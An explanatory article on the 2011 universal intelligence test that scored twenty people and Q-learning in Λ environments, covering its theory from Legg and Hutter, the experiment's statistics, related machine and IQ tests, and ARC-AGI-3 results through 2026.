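# The 2011 Universal Intelligence Test That Scored Humans and Q-Learning Alike

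## The theory behind the test

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave the same intelligence test to twenty people and to Q-learning, a simple learning algorithm. Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test had failed to place humans and machines on one scale.

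Most intelligence tests cannot compare people with programs. An IQ score ranks a person against a human population, and it is unclear which population a program would belong to. The Turing test, in which a judge converses with a hidden partner and guesses whether it is a person or a machine, rewards a machine for resembling people. The 2011 test came from a different tradition, which starts with a mathematical definition of intelligence that mentions no species and turns it into a test a person can finish in about twenty minutes.

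### Agents and environments

The definition comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). The two AI researchers collected informal definitions of intelligence by psychologists and other experts, summarised them as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and formalised each part of that phrase.

The test takes its setting from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI concerned with programs that learn from rewards. The environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. Formally, an environment is a rule that fixes the probability of each observation and reward given everything that has happened so far. An agent is a rule that fixes the probability of each action given the same history. This definition covers both a program and a person pressing keys.

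One example is a coin game. Each round, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses the number of heads: 0, 1 or 2. The agent then observes how the coins landed and earns a dollar if it guessed right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess 1 every time, which wins half the rounds, while always guessing 0 or always guessing 2 wins a quarter. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

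The agent has to infer its goal from the rewards, as an animal in training does, so the same test can be given to apes, people and programs. Legg and Hutter concede that a low score may therefore mean that the agent could not solve the task, or only that it was slow to discover what the task was.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal distribution

In the formal version, "a wide range of environments" became every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so no average can count them all equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. On an IQ test, 10 is the correct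 answer because the rule behind it is simpler. An agent that reasons this way should, on average, do well in a test that puts most of its weight on simple environments.

Simplicity then needs a measure. Kolmogorov complexity is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A trillion random bits almost certainly have a complexity of around a trillion, because no much shorter program will reproduce them. In symbols:

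K(x) = the smallest length(p) such that U(p) = x

Here x is the object, p is a program, and U is the reference machine, the universal computer or programming language used to measure program length. Any measurement requires choosing a U, and the shortest program for x will generally have a different length in Lisp than in another language. The difference is at most a fixed amount, because a translator between the two languages has a fixed length. This constant hardly matters for long objects but can dominate the result for short ones.

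The universal distribution gives an object of complexity K a weight of 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. An environment of 5 bits weighs 1/32 and one of 15 bits 1/32,768, about a thousand times less. Complexity here is a property of the environment's description and differs from difficulty. An environment can have an intricate structure and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

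### The universal intelligence measure

Putting these pieces together, Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π), summing over every μ in E

The agent under test is π, and Υ (upsilon) is its score. Each μ is one environment, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment on the chosen reference machine, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, averaged over any randomness in the environment or the agent. The cap of 1 keeps V finite even though the interaction never ends. The coin game would qualify if, for example, its prize started at half a dollar and halved each round. An agent that always guessed 1 would then have a V of 1/2, and one that always guessed 0 would have a V of 1/4.

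One can rank very simple agents by argument alone. A random agent comes near the bottom. An agent that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation ranks higher. It also beats Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which excels in a single complex environment and fails nearly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter were unsure whether people would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for input from the human senses. They left that question to experiment. The 2011 result bears directly on it, since Q-learning is also a table-keeping agent.

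### From a definition to a test

Legg and Hutter offered the formula as a definition and said it was not a practical test. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) describes the obstacles to using it as one. The sum runs over infinitely many environments, and the interaction within each one goes on forever. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable because confirming that a program is the shortest would require trying all the shorter candidates, some of which never halt, and no general method can tell which. The score also depends on the reference machine, since another machine could give the largest weights (a half, a quarter and so on) to quite different environments. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) had already shown that the measure cannot be unbiased without some constraint on that machine.

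Hernández-Orallo and Dowe thought that sampling some environments, stopping after some number of steps and approximating K would not be a sufficient repair. Sampling from the universal distribution keeps returning the same few environments, because the sixteen or so of complexity 4 or less carry about 95% of the weight. Many simple environments are also useless for telling agents apart, such as one that always gives the same reward. They therefore proposed an anytime test, which an examiner can stop at any moment and which becomes more accurate the longer it runs.

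They replaced K with a computable variant, the length of the environment's program plus the logarithm of its longest response time over a limited number of steps, so a short program that computes for hours between moves counts as complex.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also changed the rewards. If rewards are never negative, even a random agent's total keeps growing, so a larger total may only reflect a longer test. Averaging per step would help, but Legg and Hutter capped the total reward, so every agent's average shrinks towards 0 as the test gets longer. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe removed the cap, let each reward range from −1 to 1, and averaged the rewards over steps. They also admitted only environments in which a random agent's expected score is 0, so an expected score above 0 means an agent does better than chance.

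Difficulty and time both adapt to the subject. The test begins with a complexity level of 1 and a time slot of one microsecond, and then repeats four steps:

1. Choose an unused environment at the current level, raising the level by 1 if none is left.
2. Let the agent play until the slot runs out, and record its average reward R.
3. Multiply the level by 1 + R/2.
4. Make the next slot half as long again.

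The final score is the mean of R over all the environments. An agent at level 4 moves up to level 5 if it averages 0.5 and drops to level 3 if it averages −0.5. A person will score 0 in the first rounds because there is too little time to act, but at this rate the time slot exceeds one second after 35 rounds, and those rounds take less than three seconds in total.

Some details of the test are there to prevent cheating. An agent might do well on easy levels, fail slightly on a harder one to get sent back, and repeat. The level therefore falls in proportion to the negative reward, so an agent must lose many points to drop far. Another agent might act at random until it got a good score by luck, then stop acting. To prevent this, the scoring formula discards the most recent rewards as idle time passes, and the score gradually returns to 0. The people and the algorithm tested in 2011 took a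 simplified version that did not adapt.

### The Λ environment class

The anytime test sets conditions that environments must meet but doesn't specify how to find them. Generating programs at random and discarding the unsuitable ones would take a great deal of computation or even be impossible, according to *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012). The project's researchers therefore wanted a family of environments that meet the conditions by construction. *A (hopefully) Unbiased Universal Environment Class for Measuring Intelligence* (Hernandez-Orallo, 2010) provided one, known as Λ (lambda).

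The space of a Λ environment consists of cells connected by arrows, each labelled with the action that moves an agent along it. In *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011) explain that every environment contains at least three agents: the subject and two special agents, Good and Evil. Good and Evil start in different random cells and can never share one. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits, and Evil leaves negative ones. Both follow the same movement pattern. For example, 203210200 means action 2, then action 0 (stay put), then action 3, and so on, repeating when it ends. To do well, the subject has to identify Good and anticipate where it will go. In the full version of Λ, a programming language that can express any computable behaviour generates the map and the movements, so the other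 agents may also react to one another.

An environment is balanced if its rewards stay between −1 and 1 and a random agent's expected score in it is 0. In Λ, the expected score is 0 because Good and Evil are symmetric. For any run in which Good starts in one cell and Evil in another, the run with their places swapped is equally likely. Both follow the same pattern, so swapping their starting cells also swaps their paths, and every reward keeps its size but changes its sign. A random agent ignores both of them, so any given path is as likely in one run as in the other. A path that earns 0.3 in the first run earns −0.3 in the swapped one, and the average over all such pairs is 0.

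The same argument applies to any agent that ignores what it perceives, including one that never leaves its cell. Only an agent whose moves depend on its observations or rewards can have an expected score above 0. But a short exercise can still give a score far from the expected 0 by chance. In a 10,000-step trial by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, the random agent's average swung widely at first before it settled at 0.

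The other property is reward sensitivity. An environment is reward-sensitive if, whatever the agent has done so far, it still has at least two courses of action that would bring different total rewards within a set number of steps. Without this condition, an agent could get stuck early in a region where every action earns −1, or in one where every action earns 1, and the rest of the test would provide no information about the agent. Draughts fails the condition because in some positions every move loses against a competent opponent. Scoring a late defeat above an early one could fix this.

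Hernández-Orallo and Dowe chose not to require that every mistake be reversible. An agent may go through a door that locks behind it for good, provided its actions on the far side still affect its rewards. They thought that an environment where every mistake could be undone would favour greedy and less reflective behaviour. Λ as described in 2011 is more forgiving, since the subject can reach every cell from every other and so can always move towards or away from the rewards. In *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, a master's thesis from the same project, Insa Cabrera (2011) reports that earlier experiments had checked that the implemented class has the formal properties its designers intended.

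### Q-learning

Q-learning keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. In these tests a state is the contents of all the cells, in other words who is standing where. The entry estimates the reward to expect from taking that action now and the best-looking actions afterwards. After every step the algorithm corrects the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

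The reward just received is r, and s′ is the state that followed. max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry for that state. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence, and the discount γ sets how much later rewards count.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues used α = 0.05 and γ = 0.35, started every entry at 2, and shifted the rewards from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 2. Suppose the algorithm tries an action for the first time and the best entry in the next state is still 2. The discounted future is then worth 0.35 × 2 = 0.7, and the update depends only on the reward:

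| Reward | r after the shift | Bracket: r + 0.7 − 2 | Change: 0.05 × bracket | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (+1) | 2 | 0.7 | +0.035 | 2.035 |
| Neutral (0) | 1 | −0.3 | −0.015 | 1.985 |
| Bad (−1) | 0 | −1.3 | −0.065 | 1.935 |

The starting value of 2 is optimistic, because an endless run of neutral rewards is worth only 1/(1 − 0.35), or about 1.54. Even a neutral reward therefore lowers the entry, which makes an untried action look better than one that has just earned a neutral reward and encourages the algorithm to explore. One good reward raises an entry by less than 2%, so the algorithm needs many visits to separate good actions from bad reliably. It also gives little weight to later rewards, because the discount reduces a reward three steps later to about 4% of its value.

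The table has separate entries for each arrangement of the cells and no general representation of Good or Evil, so the algorithm has to learn to follow Good again in each new arrangement. A state also doesn't record how far Good and Evil are through their pattern, so two moments that look alike share the same entries even when different moves follow.

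## The experiment with twenty people and Q-learning

### Design

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues recruited twenty people from a university department, all PhD students, researchers or teaching staff aged 20 to 50. Each person took one test of seven exercises, which increased in size one cell at a time, from 3 cells to 9. The number of steps also increased, from 20 in the smallest exercise to 80 in the largest, for a total of 350. The researchers allowed for an average of four seconds per move.

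A program generated a new environment for every exercise. It randomly chose the number of actions and where each action led from each cell. It built the movement pattern for Good and Evil by adding random actions one at a time, with a fixed chance of stopping after each. On average the pattern had as many actions as the map had cells, so it could repeat about seven to nine times within an exercise.

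Q-learning took the same twenty tests as the people, with the same maps and movement patterns. The people and the program did the exercises separately, because an extra agent on the map would have complicated the task. Each side completed 140 exercises in total.

The experiment used the simplified, non-anytime version of the test. The researchers fixed its length and difficulty in advance, and speed did not count. Good and Evil repeated their random sequence of actions and did not react to anything. Subjects could see the whole map, although the original proposal suggested a partial view.

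The cells appeared on screen as coloured squares, with a thicker border around those within reach. The designers avoided symbols with an obvious meaning, such as a skull and crossbones for Evil. In one exercise, Good was a star and Evil a diamond. The subject was always a circle. An upward arrow in a green circle meant a positive reward, and a downward arrow in a red circle a negative one. Insa Cabrera explains in the thesis that ticks and crosses would have been misleading, because a move that earns a negative reward can still be the best if it leads towards better rewards. The screen showed no running total, in case a good or bad score changed how hard people tried.

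The instructions told people which symbol was theirs, that they should collect as many positive rewards as they could, and that speed did not matter. Both people and Q-learning had to discover the roles of Good and Evil for themselves. Q-learning received each scene as a string of digits. For instance, 101|000|010 describes three cells, with Good and the subject in the first, nobody in the second and Evil in the third.

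### A few steps of one exercise

One of the thesis's example maps has four cells. Action 1 leads from cell 1 to 2, 3, 4 and back to 1. Action 2 leads from cell 1 to cell 3 and from cell 4 to cell 2, and has no effect in the other two cells. Action 0 means staying put. Suppose Good and Evil alternate between actions 1 and 2, and Good starts in cell 1, Evil in cell 3 and the subject in cell 4.

The subject, Good and Evil all move at the same time. Good and Evil then leave their rewards, the subject collects whatever is in its cell, and the rewards disappear before the next step. So the subject earns a positive reward only if it ends a step in the same cell as Good.

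| Step | Good | Evil | Subject | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 4 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | +1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | +1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | +1 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | +1 |

On step 1 the subject moves to Good's cell, but Good leaves at the same moment. Staying put would have been worse, because Evil moves into cell 4. On step 2 the subject reaches Good, because action 2 leaves Good in cell 2. The same action would also move Evil there, but Good and Evil can never share a cell, so Evil stays in cell 4. On step 3 the subject stays put, and Good leaves again.

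By step 4, Good has spent two steps in cell 2 and two in cell 3. A subject that expects the pattern to continue can move to cell 4 with Good, wait there for a step, and carry on round the circle. It would earn +1 on every remaining step and finish a thirty-step exercise with an average of 28/30, or 0.93.

Even here, Q-learning cannot tell apart two moments that require different moves. The positions after steps 5 and 6 are identical, but the best next move after step 5 is to stay, and after step 6 it is to go to cell 1. Q-learning has one set of entries for both moments, while a person can distinguish them by remembering the previous step.

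### The scores

Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237. Both are close to 0.25, the score a subject gets by meeting Good on 25 more steps in every hundred than it meets Evil. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average, was 0.122 for Q-learning and 0.150 for the people. The wider human spread is to be expected, because the twenty people differed from one another, while Q-learning was the same program every time.

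To check whether the gap could be due to chance, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues used a repeated-measures analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the differences between groups with the ordinary variation in the scores and accounts for the pairing of the tests. The difference between people and Q-learning gave F(1,19) = 0.461 and P = 0.506. If the two were equally good at the test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about half of such experiments.

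The number of cells had no significant effect either (F(6,114) = 0.401, P = 0.877). Both agents averaged roughly 0.2 to 0.3 at every map size, and the difference between them did not change significantly with size (P = 0.656 for the interaction).

### Complexity and reward

A map with more cells does not necessarily have higher Kolmogorov complexity, so the researchers also estimated that complexity more directly. They wrote the movement pattern of Good and Evil as a string of digits, ran it through a standard compression program, and used the length of the output as the estimate. A compressor shortens a string by removing repetition, so a regular pattern gives a shorter output than an irregular one of the same length. One pattern of 26 digits, mostly runs of 2s with some 0s, compressed to 19 characters.

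On this measure, rewards did tend to fall as complexity rose. Across the 140 exercises, the correlation between complexity and reward was −0.444 for Q-learning and −0.257 for the people, both statistically significant. Squaring these figures shows that complexity was associated with about 20% of the variation in Q-learning's scores and 7% of the variation in the people's.

The difference also appeared when the researchers analysed each map size separately. The correlation was significant at all seven sizes for Q-learning but only with 3 and 6 cells for people, though twenty exercises per size is a small number for such a test. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people's results depended less on complexity because people kept what they had learned from one exercise to the next, but say that confirming this would take more data. Differences in ability between the people would also weaken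 the human correlation by adding variation unrelated to the environment.

The estimate is rough, as Insa Cabrera acknowledges. It leaves out the map. It also probably reflects the patterns' length more than their regularity, because most were too short for a compressor to find much repetition in them. Even so, the correlations are evidence that the scores were not just noise. Longer or less regular patterns made the task harder for both the people and Q-learning, as the theory predicts.

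### What "no significant difference" means here

A non-significant result can mean that two groups are nearly equal, or that the experiment was too small to detect a difference. A confidence interval helps to tell these apart. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not publish one for the gap between Q-learning and the people, but their figures are enough for an approximate calculation, which is not part of their paper:

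1. The gap is 0.259 − 0.237 = 0.022.
2. With only two groups, F is the square of the gap divided by its standard error. The square root of 0.461 is 0.679, so the standard error is 0.022/0.679, or about 0.032.
3. With twenty pairs, a 95% interval extends 2.09 standard errors to each side, which is 0.068.
4. The interval for Q-learning minus humans therefore runs from about −0.05 to 0.09.

The calculation assumes that the published means are averages of the twenty per-test scores, with all seven exercises counting equally. The published standard deviations fit this assumption, since they give the same standard error if a person's score and Q-learning's score on the same test correlated at about 0.45, which is plausible for two subjects facing the same environments.

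The interval includes 0, but also sizeable differences in both directions. It runs from a human lead of 0.05, roughly a fifth of Q-learning's score, to a Q-learning lead of 0.09, more than a third of the human score. An observed gap of less than about 0.07 would not have been significant in an experiment of this size. To show that the two were equal, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand how small a difference was negligible, then collect enough data for the whole interval to fall within that margin.

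The interval does provide evidence against a large human advantage. If people were far better than Q-learning at these exercises, a gap of 0.2 or 0.3 in their favour should have been easy to see. This is enough for the researchers' main argument, which relies on the expected human lead being absent, not on exactly equal scores.

Their 2011 paper says that "humans are not better than Q-learning in this test", which is slightly too strong because the data don't rule out a small human lead. Later wording is more careful. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) says the results "did not show a clear victory of humans over AI agents". A press statement from Dowe's university, *Keeping tabs on Skynet* (Monash University, 2011), reported that Q-learning "scored competitively" and that Dowe considered the first results ambiguous. It also said that the people and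 the program took different versions of the test, which is misleading because only the interface differed.

### Tuning and memory

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues chose Q-learning's settings by testing 20 learning rates with 20 discount factors, running each of the 400 combinations for 1,000 sessions on random environments. They acknowledge that this tuning benefited the algorithm.

But those sessions lasted 10,000 steps, 125 times as long as the longest exercise in the test. The best settings for a long run may not be the best for a short one, and a learning rate of 0.05 seems slow when Q-learning has only 20 to 80 steps to learn.

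The slow learning rate may have done little harm, because Q-learning always picks the action with the highest entry for the current state. A single reward is enough to move an action above or below the untried ones, however small the change. In a short exercise, the algorithm therefore mostly repeats a move that was rewarded in the same arrangement and otherwise tries another. The discount matters more, because with a value above 0.5, a neutral reward on the first try would have raised the entry, and the algorithm would have kept repeating moves that brought no reward. The chosen value of 0.35 avoids this. The tuning probably helped, but the researchers report no scores for other settings on the short exercises, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

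The people had an advantage because Q-learning started every exercise from scratch, while a person who had worked out the roles of Good and Evil could remember them in all the later ones. Only the general idea carried over, since each exercise had a new map and a new pattern.

### What the people reported

After the test, the people filled in a questionnaire, which Insa Cabrera summarises in the thesis. Most found the test motivating but hard. Most also said they had mainly tried moves at random until about halfway through, when they understood how the exercises worked. By that point a person would have finished three or four of the seven exercises, or 90 to 140 of the 350 steps. The great majority eventually noticed Good and Evil and realised that each followed a pattern, but they found the patterns hard to memorise, and nobody noticed that both followed the same one.

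Insa Cabrera sees this late understanding as the reason for the low and widely spread human scores in the early exercises. A simpler explanation for the spread is that an average over 20 steps varies more by chance than an average over 80. And if understanding came halfway, human scores should have risen in the second half, but the analysis found no significant change across the seven exercises. Perhaps people improved just as the patterns got longer, and the two effects cancelled out. Every test went from the smallest map to the largest, so we can't tell from the data. Presenting the exercises in a random order would have helped separate the two effects.

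People also complained that the colours of the cells distracted them from working out where the rewards came from. The colours had nothing to do with the rewards, but people couldn't know that at the start and had to rule them out. Q-learning didn't have to, because its string of digits listed only who was in which cell. Insa Cabrera thinks people might have scored higher without the colours. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later proposed that a fair interface should neither add information about the task nor hide any.

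### The sample and the missing baseline

The twenty people, all from one department, were a small and unusual sample. Insa-Cabrera expected them to have above-average intellectual abilities, so a sample of the general population would probably have scored lower, if anything. Longer exercises would not necessarily have favoured the people either. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues note that people already found some of the most complex patterns very difficult, while Q-learning needs many steps to reach its best performance and might have outscored them.

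The scores of 0.237 and 0.259 are also hard to judge, because the only reference point is the 0 that a random agent can expect. If the standard deviations describe the twenty per-test scores, the human average is about seven standard errors above 0 and Q-learning's is more than nine, so both clearly did better than chance. A subject that knew the pattern in advance could score far higher, because once it shared a cell with Good it could take the same action as Good on nearly every step. We don't know how close a subject could come to that if it had to discover the pattern within 20 to 80 steps.

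A simple program with a fixed rule would have been a more useful comparison, such as one that steps into Good's cell whenever it is within reach and otherwise moves at random while avoiding Evil. Insa Cabrera had already written such a program, but ran it only on long exercises. If it had scored about 0.25 on the short ones too, the people and Q-learning could have got their scores without learning any movement pattern.

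## Evidence from other tests

### Machines only

In a companion study without people, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues ran four programs for 10,000 steps each. Two were Q-learning and a random agent. The third was the fixed-rule program that chases Good, which they called the "trivial follower". The fourth was an "oracle", which knows where Good will be after the next move and goes there if it can.

In one environment of 8 cells, Good and Evil repeated the pattern 203210200. The oracle averaged about 0.83, Q-learning 0.625, the trivial follower just under 0.5 and the random agent 0. The follower heads for Good's current cell, so it usually arrives as Good leaves and catches up only when Good stands still. Four of the nine actions in the pattern are 0 (stay put), which alone would give the follower a score of about 0.44. Good also stands still whenever its next action doesn't lead to another cell.

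The follower scores nearly 0.5 in this environment without learning anything. In the short exercises that people took, it would have spent more of its time searching for Good. But even half that score would match the averages of about 0.25 that people and Q-learning reached.

The same order held on average over 100 random environments with 3 cells and another 100 with 9, although Insa-Cabrera and colleagues plotted these averages without giving figures. Q-learning overtook the follower only after learning for a long time, and it took longer on the larger maps. Good, Evil and the subject can be arranged in 18 ways with 3 cells and 648 ways with 9, so there is more to learn on a larger map.

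Q-learning's score also fell as complexity rose, while the other three programs' scores hardly changed. This time the researchers measured complexity by compressing a description of both the map and the pattern, then multiplying the compressed length by the pattern's length. Patterns in this study averaged about a hundred actions. On a map with 18 arrangements, a pattern that long keeps returning to the same arrangement with a different next move, which probably explains much of the fall.

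Random play earned nothing, and a learning program did worse when the pattern was more complex, so the environments worked as their designers intended. These results don't show whether the scores measure intelligence. The oracle came first because its programmers gave it information that the others lacked. People also could not easily have taken this version of the test, since 10,000 steps at four seconds each would take 11 hours.

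Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a machine-only test that stays closer to Legg and Hutter's formula. The test, known as the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient or AIQ, uses random computer programs as environments. They are written in BF, a tiny language with eight commands for moving along a tape, changing a symbol, reading, writing and looping, to which Legg and Veness added a command that writes a random symbol. The test works as follows:

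1. Generate random bits until they form a complete program.
2. Discard the program if it lacks a command to read or to write, or if it computes for too long between moves.
3. Let the agent play for a fixed number of steps. At each step the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward, from −100 to 100, and an observation.
4. Run the same program again with the sign of every reward reversed, so that random play has an expected score of 0.
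5. Repeat with many programs and average the results.

This procedure avoids calculating Kolmogorov complexity. It draws any given n-bit program with probability 2^(−n), so simple environments get their extra weight by appearing more often. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had warned that such sampling would keep returning the same few environments, and almost 40% of the usable programs did have ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness reduced the problem by sampling more heavily where scores varied most, which halved the share of these short programs. They corrected for the uneven sampling when computing the average.

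The study tested six kinds of agent. Apart from one that acted at random, the simplest was Freq, which tracks the average reward of each action and ignores its observations. Next came ordinary Q-learning, then a version that also credits earlier actions for a reward, and then one that adjusts its own learning rate. The most advanced was MC-AIXI, which builds a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures. It approximates AIXI, a theoretical agent with the highest possible universal intelligence.

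With 100,000 steps per program, the agents ranked in this order, from the random agent up to MC-AIXI. The order changed little when Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols on the tape or swapped the positions of the reward and the observation. But MC-AIXI learned slowly and lost its lead on shorter runs, and attempts to fix this failed. The length of a test can therefore affect which agent comes first, and the 2011 exercises were very short.

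AIQ is good evidence that one can approximate the universal intelligence measure and get a sensible ranking of learning algorithms. It provides no evidence about where people would rank, because no people took it. At four seconds a move, a person would take 111 hours to complete 100,000 steps for a single program, and the researchers used about 10,000 programs for most agents. People might also do badly, since many of the environments from programs of about 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible to Legg and Veness when they inspected them.

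The Λ environments had also ranked programs sensibly, but they still failed to separate people from Q-learning. The agents in these studies were mostly reinforcement learners, some of them direct improvements on others, so researchers could predict their order with some confidence. A test that ranks these agents correctly can still misjudge a subject as different as a person.

### Human tests taken by machines

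There is plenty of evidence about what human scores mean on tests designed for people, but it is an open question whether the same score means the same thing for a program.

The C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado introduced in 1998, connected such tests with the mathematical theory. It consists of letter series to complete, much like those in IQ tests, but the researchers generated the series by computer and measured the complexity of each one, k, which is roughly the number of instructions in the shortest program that produces the series. They used values of k from 7 to 14 because series below 7 looked trivial and those above 14 were very hard even for them.

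People took the C-test along with some conventional IQ tests, and the two sets of scores correlated strongly. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) acknowledge that the experiment was amateurish and that scores on many other difficult tasks would also correlate with IQ. Still, the result suggested that a test derived from Kolmogorov complexity could measure something close to what psychologists mean by intelligence.

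In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe presented a program that scored above the human average of 100 on some of the IQ tests it took. It was a third-year undergraduate project with about 960 lines of Perl and a list of 25,143 words. It handled two kinds of question: finding the missing number or letter in a series, and finding a prefix or suffix that completes several words. On every other kind, the researchers gave it the score expected from guessing.

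For number series, the program tried a short list of rules, such as adding a constant, multiplying by a constant, or adding the two previous terms. One of its harder examples was 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19. Each term is the sum of the previous two plus 2, so the answer is 32. The program only had to check rules its programmer had supplied, whereas a person has to think of them. It could also solve some of the more complex C-test series and score slightly better than people on that test overall.

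Nobody involved thought the Perl program was intelligent, and its success doesn't mean that IQ tests are invalid for people. People who are good at number series tend to be good at many other mental tasks, so a few dozen questions can reveal a lot about a person's general ability. Psychologists call the common factor behind these correlations g. The correlations were found in people and may not hold for programs. A person's large vocabulary usually comes from years of reading and learning, but the program had its word list from the start, so its success with words revealed nothing about its ability to learn.

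Difficulty has the same problem. Psychologists can call a question hard if few people answer it correctly, but a programmer can write a program that fails the easy questions and answers the hard ones. Researchers cannot average over machines instead, because there is no natural population of machines to sample. Series completion, for example, depends strongly on g in people but is easy to program. Reading distorted letters probably depends very little on g, yet websites used it for years to keep programs out.

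*Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, later reviewed about thirty programs that took intelligence tests, half of them published since 2011. Very few could handle more than one kind of test, and many had most of the solution built in. The review recommended generating new questions of many kinds to prevent programs from succeeding by specialising, but warned that a program could still use a separate specialised routine for each kind.

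Specialisation explains the Perl program's scores better than it explains the 2011 result. Q-learning was not designed for Λ environments and had to learn each one from rewards. The 2011 test removed the most obvious flaw of using IQ tests on machines, and people still did not outscore Q-learning.

One could respond by choosing questions that people can answer and current programs cannot. In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman offered to have a new set of intelligence tests created for Watson, the IBM program that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied that questions chosen to defeat machines would, like those distorted letters, distinguish people from the programs of the day, and examiners would have to keep replacing them as AI improved.

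### Humans and machines together

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, is a test of roughly this kind. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small video games that the test's developers designed by hand. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. People and models are told only that they are playing a game, that they should try to win, and which actions are available.

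Each game has several levels, which combine more and more of its rules. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols, but relied on what they call core knowledge, which people have from early life. It consists of basic geometry and the understanding that objects persist and collide, that things fall, and that some objects pursue goals. This knowledge is of little use in a Λ environment, because random arrows connect the cells and the map need not resemble any physical space.

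The foundation tested the games on members of the public in San Francisco and kept a game only if at least two people completed it, which is what it means by its claim that people can solve 100% of the games. About ten people tried each game, and many failed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only 2 of 12 completed another. Adding up the list gives 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%.

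The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level, the examiners take the median number of actions among the people who finished it, divide by the number the agent used, and square the result. If people needed 10 actions and the agent needed 20, the agent scores 25%. The examiners stop an agent once it has used five times the human median. An agent can score at most 115% on a level, so an unusually fast solution cannot make up for many poor ones.

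Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the fifth, for a total of 15. An agent that finishes only the first three levels at the human pace scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions, it scores 10%. The final score is the average over all games, and an agent's score on each game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels it completed.

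The human reference point of 100% is therefore the pace of the median finisher on every level. The average score of the people tested must have been much lower, since most attempts on the public games ended before the last level.

At launch, the best of four leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the hidden games used for testing models. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the next generation, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, also stayed below 1%. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78% by July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The highest score on the standard setup is now 81.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

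| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much this matters. No leading model had got past the first level of one game that 8 of 11 people had completed. With the two settings switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels.

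In November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) attributed the 99.9% score of GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor to the adapter. The standard setup is useful for comparing models from different companies on equal terms, but the adapter seems at least as fair for comparing models with people, because a human player also remembers what they were thinking a few moves ago.

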